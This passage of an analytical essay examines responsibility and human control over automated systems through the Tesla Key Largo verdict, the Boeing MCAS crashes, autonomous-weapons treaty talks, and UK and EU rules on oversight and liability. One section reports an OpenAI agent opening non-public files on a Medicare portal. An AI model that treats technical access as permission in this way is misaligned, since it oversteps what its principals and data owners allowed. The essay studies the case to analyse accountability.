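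Tesla asked the trial court to throw out the verdict. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), it made several arguments:

- The car was not defective, and McGee was the sole cause of the injuries.
- Tesla had no duty to warn him but did so extensively, and a further warning would not have prevented the crash.
- The jury should not have heard Elon Musk's statements, evidence about the crash data, or accounts of other accidents that were not similar enough.
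- The damages were too high. Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla owed, and the US Constitution limits them to the same amount as the compensation.

If compensation is $42.3 million, as Tesla calculates, the first of these limits would allow punitive damages of about $127 million and the second about $42 million. Tesla also wanted the total compensation cut to $69 million at most, which would reduce its one-third share to about $23 million.

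Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Curley (2026) reports that the victims' side told the court the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. In November, Tesla was still arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026). The court had not yet ruled.

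Outside groups joined the appeal mainly to argue about incentives. A manufacturers' association said the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The US Chamber of Commerce and its allies fear it will hurt innovation (Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). All three have an obvious interest in the dispute, and one verdict is little evidence for either side.

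Whether McGee was reckless and whether Tesla was at fault are separate questions. Even if McGee was reckless, Tesla's claim that he was the sole cause holds only if no reasonable change to the car would have made a difference, or if Tesla had no duty to make one. Musk's public statements could explain why McGee expected the car to brake, but the argument that he was misled is weakened by the fact that no carmaker had told him he could stop looking at the road at 62 mph.

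The car did not track the reasons that mattered, since it kept going although the road ahead was not clear and two people were standing there. If McGee's foot was on the accelerator, the car was responding to a very proximal signal that conflicted with his wish to get home without killing anyone. The tracing condition fails in much the same way as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's story of the programmers and the commanders. Tesla understood the system's limits but held that the driver was responsible for its use, and the driver, who did have that responsibility, overestimated the system.

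McGee had a great deal of control, and the jury still did not put all the blame on him, so he was not a moral crumple zone. Awad and colleagues had worried that jurors would be too lenient towards carmakers, but these jurors were not, at least after hearing evidence about the design.

### Who held the crash data

The Key Largo trial also showed how much tracing can depend on access to records. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), an opinion piece that relies on Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts, reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. The piece also reports that when a police investigator asked for data, a Tesla lawyer told him what to write in his request, and Tesla then sent him call logs and an owner's manual, but not the crash data.

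The police also took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where technicians said the data was corrupted. Tesla told the victims' side for years that the data did not exist, and admitted having it only after forensic experts found traces of the upload on the computer. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, the recording showed that Autopilot was on and that McGee's hands were off the wheel.

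Techdirt is openly hostile to Tesla, and Tesla argued in its motion that the court should not have admitted this evidence. A family waiting for an answer could not tell a mistaken search from a deliberate refusal. Either way, only the company that might be liable had the record that could show it. Even a perfect log does not help with tracing if investigators cannot get it. A simple remedy would be for the car to keep its own copy, or to send one to an independent body at the same time.

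### A driver who overrode the automation

People sometimes blame automation for what a human did. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

News reports differ on which system was on. Law360 says it was Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, says it was Full Self-Driving and adds that NHTSA is also investigating. The difference would matter for judging what the car should have handled by itself, but it matters less for the main finding because the accelerator overrode whichever system was on.

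A Tesla drove into a house with its automation switched on, but the pedal data points to the driver rather than the software as the cause. Without that data, people might have blamed the software, and witnesses could not easily have corrected them because nobody outside the car can see a driver's foot. Logs can therefore help disprove a driver's false excuse as easily as they can help show that a company was at fault.

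However, the log records what the driver's foot did, not why. Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. If that happened here, the driver had causal control over the car but was not doing what they intended. The finding also does not establish criminal guilt, for which prosecutors would have to show what the driver intended or ignored.

The car responded to the pedal, so it tracked the driver's most proximal signal. A car that overrides its driver to avoid a collision, like Lucy's in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, would not have accelerated into a house. But a driver may also need full power to get off a railway crossing, and a car that wrongly withheld it could kill her. Whether designers should allow the override is worth asking, but the acceleration was still the driver's action, not the software's.

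Tesla makes a similar point about McGee's foot on the accelerator in Key Largo, but the jury still found the company partly at fault. A pressed accelerator shows that the driver was affecting the car's speed, but not whether the design had encouraged him to stop watching the road, which was one of the main issues in Florida. The Texas pedal data gives no reason to suspect that the design had that effect there.

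### The software Boeing left out of the manual

Pilots, like drivers, can lack information that somebody else has. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

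The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The US Department of Justice said in 2021 that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about the software, and that manuals and training materials lacked information about it as a result. Unlike some neural networks, MCAS could be understood by its developers. Boeing could have explained to pilots in one paragraph what it did and that a single bad sensor could activate it. In Burrell's terms, this was opacity through secrecy, which disclosure would have removed.

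The Ethiopian pilots knew about the MCAS software but could not use that knowledge in time to prevent the second crash. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the regulator had told pilots how to cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. The Ethiopian pilots did this, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

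Like the wolf and husky classifier, MCAS failed at world-tracking because it responded to a sensor reading that usually accompanies a dangerous angle, rather than to the angle itself. Tracing failed in the cockpit of the first plane, where nobody could know what they were dealing with, but it leads to people at Boeing who knew what the software did and decided what to tell the pilots.

The aftermath partly fits Elish's idea. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures, but that explanation did not last after investigators described the software. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Because the pilots did not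 end up with the blame and nobody was convicted, the outcome resembles the problem of many hands more than a moral crumple zone.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

When something goes wrong with a software agent, there may be nobody controlling it. SBS News reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files in June on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about it in September. In October, OpenAI said its response had not been good enough, according to The Straits Times.

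The agent failed to respond to the fact that the files were not public, which was an important reason not to access them. A person who finds an office door unlocked usually understands that this is not an invitation to read the papers inside. If the agent treated access as permission, it relied on what the portal technically allowed without accounting for what the people responsible for the files wanted.

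Who could answer for the incident changed over time. In June, the Australian government could not ask for an explanation because it did not know about the incident. Whoever had set the agent its task might not have known either, since opening a file causes no visible damage. People at OpenAI were best able to reconstruct what happened because they could examine the agent's records. Once they knew, they could at least have told the government which files the agent had opened. The government is also partly responsible if a fault in its portal let the agent in, but it cannot explain that to the public until it learns of the incident.

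Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sends out an agent is strictly answerable for it. If so, the Medicare case shows that this duty needs a deadline. An explanation in September still lets the government repair the portal, but the government has lost three months in which it might have limited any harm. The tracing condition requires someone to have understood in June what the agent might do, and the company's admission in October shows only that someone was willing to accept responsibility for the response.

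No one here is an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone, because no operator was sitting next to the agent. This could change as companies ask employees to approve what agents do. An employee who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day would be in much the same position as the operator with the button and the light.

### What a single case can establish

An investigation of one accident can reveal a mechanism that crash counts don't show. In the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian whenever it reclassified her. Uber's test fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times before that crash. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the software in control, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. Someone who saw only these numbers might have concluded that other drivers were the main danger.

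Another mechanism might have contributed to the 33 collisions. Most of them were rear-end crashes, and Elish noticed a similar pattern in Google's test cars. She suggests that a car may drive so cautiously that it surprises the drivers behind it, who then take the blame for a misunderstanding. Nobody can confirm this from the totals, but investigators could examine some of the crashes in detail.

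A single case can also disprove a general claim. The second 737 MAX crash shows that informing operators does not always give them control, and the Key Largo verdict shows that juries do not always put all the blame on the driver.

A single case cannot show how often something happens. Investigators know that Uber's software misclassified one pedestrian with fatal results, but they do not know how many others it misclassified harmlessly. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rules, but that count does not show how many of its 254 operators in Tempe used their phones, because managers mostly checked the recordings after somebody had reported a problem.

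The cases that become public are also unusual. Most of those above involve a death, and the Key Largo case reached a verdict only because the two sides did not settle. If Tesla had accepted the $60 million offer, the jury would not have made its finding of 33 per cent, and the public might never have heard the dispute over the crash data. Lawyers in later cases may cite that percentage, but it reflects one jury's view of one driver, one car and the evidence it heard.

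## How laws and treaties define human control

People who write laws and treaties have to decide in advance who counts as controlling a machine, what that person must be able to know and do, and who is responsible if they can't. Negotiators have argued over these questions about weapons for more than a decade, and the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from that debate.

### Control over a weapon or over its effects

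In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" and called for such control over individual attacks. A few months earlier, the US Department of Defense had called for commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The two standards can differ in practice because a commander may exercise judgment before launching a weapon but have no control over it afterwards.

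States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether it would be binding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft as of December 2025, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under this description, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human has set the parameters of its targets.

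Whether a person has chosen a target or only described one is therefore important. Hours before the group adopted its final report, its chair stated for the record how the group understood the definition, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Under that understanding, people planning an attack determine the group of targets when they pick out a particular enemy formation themselves, but the weapon selects the targets if they name only a class, such as tanks, and it identifies which objects belong to that class. The chair added that the weapon's capabilities matter, rather than what its makers designed it for.

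The December draft has a sentence on control that begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" and gives the purpose as making the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. States should ensure this through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses whether an attack would be lawful;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
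- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

In the last week of negotiations, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, recommended putting "human" before both nouns. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the debate. Israel preferred the new order because the old phrase could suggest that a human must control the weapon for as long as it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only part of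 what keeps a weapon within the law, and that human judgement is the essential part. Greece could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The driver approaching the stopped truck had the same problem, but a road safety agency would respond by slowing the machine down, whereas Singapore wanted to remove the requirement.

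The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the law of war obliges people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, which does not always require direct control over the weapon. A crew that cannot stop each shot can still decide where in the sky the system may fire and for how long. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly hold that a controller can be far away in space and time. But a crew controls the effects only if it can predict them, so this kind of control requires more advance knowledge than pressing a stop button does.

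Bangladesh worried that human involvement could become remote or merely procedural, and that wording such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. It had reason to worry, since delegations disagreed about whether the listed measures were mandatory. The ICRC said that all of them were required, while Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

### What the experts adopted

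The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, sets out measures for exercising them, and adds measures on responsibility and accountability. Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating that the terms "control" and "human judgement" create no new legal standard and do not call for constant direct control.

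By then, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that removed the text's references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Without the reference to ethics, a weapon has to track only legal reasons. These already cover a great deal, including the protection of soldiers who have surrendered, such as those in Sparrow's example. The removal of predictability and reliability from the report is more serious, because an examiner would test for both. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had treated them as part of putting the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. That ban still applies, but the report no longer specifies what a state would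 have to show.

The ICRC also wanted to limit these weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks and warships, and to ban those that target people. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that still treats the bus as a target is responding to a use that has ended. A tank seldom stops being a military object, so a weapon limited to tanks would make fewer such mistakes, which would improve tracking with the same sensors and software. An earlier draft contained the limit to objectives by nature, but the July draft contained neither that limit nor a ban on targeting people.

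The most telling change for tracing is that the draft would now ensure only that a weapon *can* be understood. The chair explained on 3 September, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that it is difficult to ensure that people do understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept a person who is in a position to understand. On its own, however, the weaker wording could describe a commander who has a manual but has never opened it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding a key component of meaningful human control. It welcomes the measures in the December draft that would help produce this understanding, which are understandable interfaces, instructions, and training in what a weapon can and cannot do.

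The December draft also rules out a responsibility gap by declaring that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Panama argued that human control is necessary because somebody has to be legally responsible for a war crime. Even with this declaration, an officer may be unable to foresee what a learning system will do, and a court would then have to decide whether he had the knowledge and intent that criminal law usually requires.

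### Two more years

When the Convention's Review Conference took up the report in November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. On 21 November, the conference instead told the experts to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the experts are to recommend in 2028 its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol.

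In September, Stop Killer Robots counted 70 of the Convention's 128 parties in favour of negotiating a treaty, and during the conference it counted more than 95 countries supporting one. The month before the conference, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. But the Convention works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments.

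The best argument against new prohibitions is that the law of war already applies to every weapon. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for them, that autonomous weapons might reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye does not want the experts' work to become the basis of a binding instrument.

Austria replied that the alternative is a multitude of national interpretations. This seems right about control. Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, but if each state decides for itself how well its commanders must understand a weapon, the rule will mean different things in different armies. In a joint statement from Human Rights Watch (2026), three campaign groups had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol because militaries are already testing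 and deploying such weapons. A protocol would not necessarily solve the problem, because it would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join, and any version they accept may be no stricter than their current practice.

The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported.

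### The user-in-charge

Britain has gone furthest in creating a new legal role for the person in an automated car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car passes the *self-driving test* if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can use that feature to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. A car that needs a driver to watch it therefore fails the test, even if it steers well. The government must set safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

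The Act divides what a driver used to do between a company and a person:

- The *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for the car continuing to pass the test. A regulator can fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding it, is a crime, with a heavier penalty if somebody dies as a result.
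- The *user-in-charge* is a person who sits where they could take control while an authorised feature drives. They commit no offence through the way the car is driven. They must still be fit to drive, and they keep duties such as insuring the car.

If the user has to take over, the car must issue a *transition demand* and leave enough time to respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out. Some features don't need a user-in-charge, but a licensed operator must then oversee the trip.

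This comes close to the rule that ability should cover authority and authority should cover responsibility, because users do not answer for obstacles that nobody asked them to watch for. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it is not authorised to. This addresses one source of the confusion in the car that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues audited.

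Tracing also becomes easier, because the entity accepts responsibility before the car is sold and cannot later claim that the terms of use passed it to the customer. But a company can hold an authorisation without any engineer understanding what the car does in snow. Whether someone does will depend on what evidence the regulator requires. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Until authorisations begin, no private car in Britain can have a user-in-charge.

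The UN's vehicle regulations, which Britain and the EU apply but the United States does not, turn some of these ideas into engineering requirements. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep to a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The system has to check that the driver is available, ask them to take over when necessary, and start a manoeuvre to stop safely if they don't respond. Except in a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting that manoeuvre. That is more than three times the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found, so even a slow driver has a fair chance of taking over in time.

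Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, which requires the driver to watch continuously. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn them within seconds if they look away for too long, and slow to a stop if they keep ignoring the warnings. The Tesla in Culver City let its driver go ten minutes without touching the wheel. The regulation would have helped with that driver's distractions, a bagel and a handheld device, but not with the test-track drivers who looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it.

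### One crash in two countries

Suppose a car driving itself at 70 mph doesn't detect a stopped truck, gives no warning, and hits the truck, injuring the trucker. The person behind the wheel was reading a message. In one version the car has a Level 2 feature, and in the other it has a feature whose user is allowed to read. For the British version of the second car, suppose the Act is fully in force and the car is authorised.

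In the United States, liability for self-driving cars comes mostly from state law. According to a law-firm advisory in the National Law Review, no federal statute covers this liability, and victims normally have to prove that a driver was negligent or that a product was defective.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: the person reading | A driver, who can be prosecuted for careless or dangerous driving | A driver, who can be sued for negligence and prosecuted under state law |
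| Level 2: who compensates the trucker | The driver's insurer, once the driver's fault is shown; the trucker may also sue the maker over a defect | The driver, the maker or both, depending on what a jury finds and on state law |
| Self-driving: the person reading | A user-in-charge, immune from prosecution for the driving | Unclear; may share liability, particularly if the dispute is about a handover |
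| Self-driving: who compensates the trucker | The car's insurer, without proof of anyone's fault; it can then try to recover the money from the maker | Whoever the trucker can show was negligent or supplied a defective product |
| Self-driving: what the company risks | Fines, or losing the authorisation | Lawsuits, a federal recall and, in California, a police notice |

In the second version, the British rules are better for both the user and the trucker. The user knows beforehand that reading is allowed, and the trucker gets paid without having to find out why the software failed. The insurer, which has engineers and lawyers, handles the dispute with the manufacturer. In an American court, the trucker may have to show what was wrong with the design, and the user may have to show that they received no request to take over. According to the National Law Review, some carmakers have withdrawn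 from Level 3 because of such disputes.

Most people who use automation in their own cars supervise a Level 2 system, and for them the comparison is different. The British Act gives them no protection and leaves the ordinary law in place, under which a careless supervisor is a careless driver. American juries may be better placed to consider whether the design encouraged the carelessness, and in the Key Largo case a jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. British courts can also hear product claims, but the 2024 Act contains no rule for dividing blame between an inattentive supervisor and the company whose system was hard to supervise.

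Police in California used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer or operator, for example when a car passes a stopped school bus. The state considers these notices when it decides on permits. Companies must also run an emergency hotline and let responders speak to their remote operators. They must be able to keep cars out of an area within two minutes of a request, which gives police a kind of control that passengers don't have.

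In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers of self-driving cars to submit a *safety case*, a documented argument that their car is safe, and would override state bans on making these cars. It would not change who is liable. It passed a subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 and was still before the full House committee in spring 2026. A competing Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, focuses on safety and on limiting where the cars may operate. Scholars have also proposed judging software by the standard of a "reasonable computer driver", but no legislature has adopted it. Nobody has yet agreed on what is reasonable for such a driver, which is the difficulty Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raised about bridges and learning systems. Britain's standard of a careful and competent human driver is at least familiar, but a car that met it on average could still miss a truck that any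 human would see.

### The EU's duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed general rule on human oversight. It covers *high-risk* AI systems, including those that help select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both.

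The person who does the overseeing must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Herbert, the personnel manager in Kozlovski's example who rejected April because a biased program told him to, shows what each would change:

- *Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies.* The provider would have to tell Herbert about weaknesses it knew of. If it had never tested the program for bias against Black women, Herbert could hardly discover the problem from one application.
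- *Stay aware of automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Herbert might be a little more careful, but awareness alone does not tell him which recommendation to doubt.
- *Interpret the output correctly.* He would at least know whether a score means that April is unqualified or only that she ranks below others.
- *Disregard, override or reverse the output.* He would have the authority to interview her anyway.
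- *Stop the system safely.* This is useful once somebody has noticed a pattern.

Article 14 adds a requirement for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. April may have a right to a meaningful explanation of the program's role in the decision, which would give her part of what Kozlovski says Herbert cannot provide.

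This is quite a good version of the tracing condition because it requires the same person to have both knowledge and power. It does less to meet the tracking condition, because an overseer who can override a program makes the outcome respond to good reasons only when they notice that the program has failed to account for one. Tracking depends mostly on other articles of the Act, which cover accuracy and the quality of training data.

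The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety legislation. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. The Act does not apply to military systems at all.

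### Proving a defect in a system nobody can explain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with opacity differently. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be extremely difficult for a trucker hit by a vehicle controlled by a neural network.

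Under the Directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that she faces excessive difficulties even with all the evidence, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

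These rules change who loses when nobody can explain the system, but they don't explain it. Under the older rule, a victim who could not show why the car had failed to brake received no compensation, so the system's opacity protected the manufacturer. Now the manufacturer has a reason to keep good logs and build software it can explain, since it may need both to rebut a presumption against it. The disclosure rule would also have mattered in the dispute over the Key Largo crash data.

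If a defect and a driver's mistake together injure a third person, the Directive does not let the manufacturer pay that person less because the driver was also at fault. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. A European court that found the car defective could make the manufacturer pay the victims in full and leave it to seek a contribution from the driver.

The trucker could still lose. A maker of a Level 2 car can argue that missing a stationary vehicle is no malfunction, because the feature was never supposed to detect all of them and the manual says so. The court would have to decide what safety people are entitled to expect. The maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict it. This defence may be hard to use for Matthias's learning machines.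 The Directive counts a product's ability to go on learning among the facts that bear on whether it is defective, so a company that releases a machine knowing it will change can't easily treat the change as an outside event.

This kind of liability gets victims paid, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame or put anyone in control before the crash.

### Oversight as a way of assigning blame

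A duty to oversee can do harm if the overseer is unable to carry it out. A company could appoint someone, give them a stop button and a training course, and then blame them when the system fails. In that case, the law would require what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Experiments on supervision support this worry, since they show attentive people missing failures that they had the power to correct. Article 14 may even make matters worse if customers trust a system because it has an overseer and test it less thoroughly than they otherwise would.

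Defenders of these rules can reply that the duties do not fall only on the person at the controls. Article 14 addresses the provider first. It also requires oversight to be *effective*, so a stop button that nobody can use in time should not comply. The British Act removes a duty that people perform badly. The December weapons draft calls for both individual accountability and measures against automation bias. Abolishing oversight would also leave nobody able to stop a system that had plainly gone wrong.

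The reply is sound where a text sets a measurable requirement. An inspector can time the ten seconds in Regulation 157 and check whether the car then stops. The reply is much weaker where the text requires only that a person be "enabled" to understand, or that a weapon "can be understood", because a provider might satisfy that with documents. Regulators could instead ask for evidence from trials. They could insert known errors into the system's output and count how many of those errors trained overseers catch in the time they would have in practice. If most people fail at the task, regulators could refuse to count it as oversight. For weapons, the experts who meet in 2027 would first have to put reliability back into the text.
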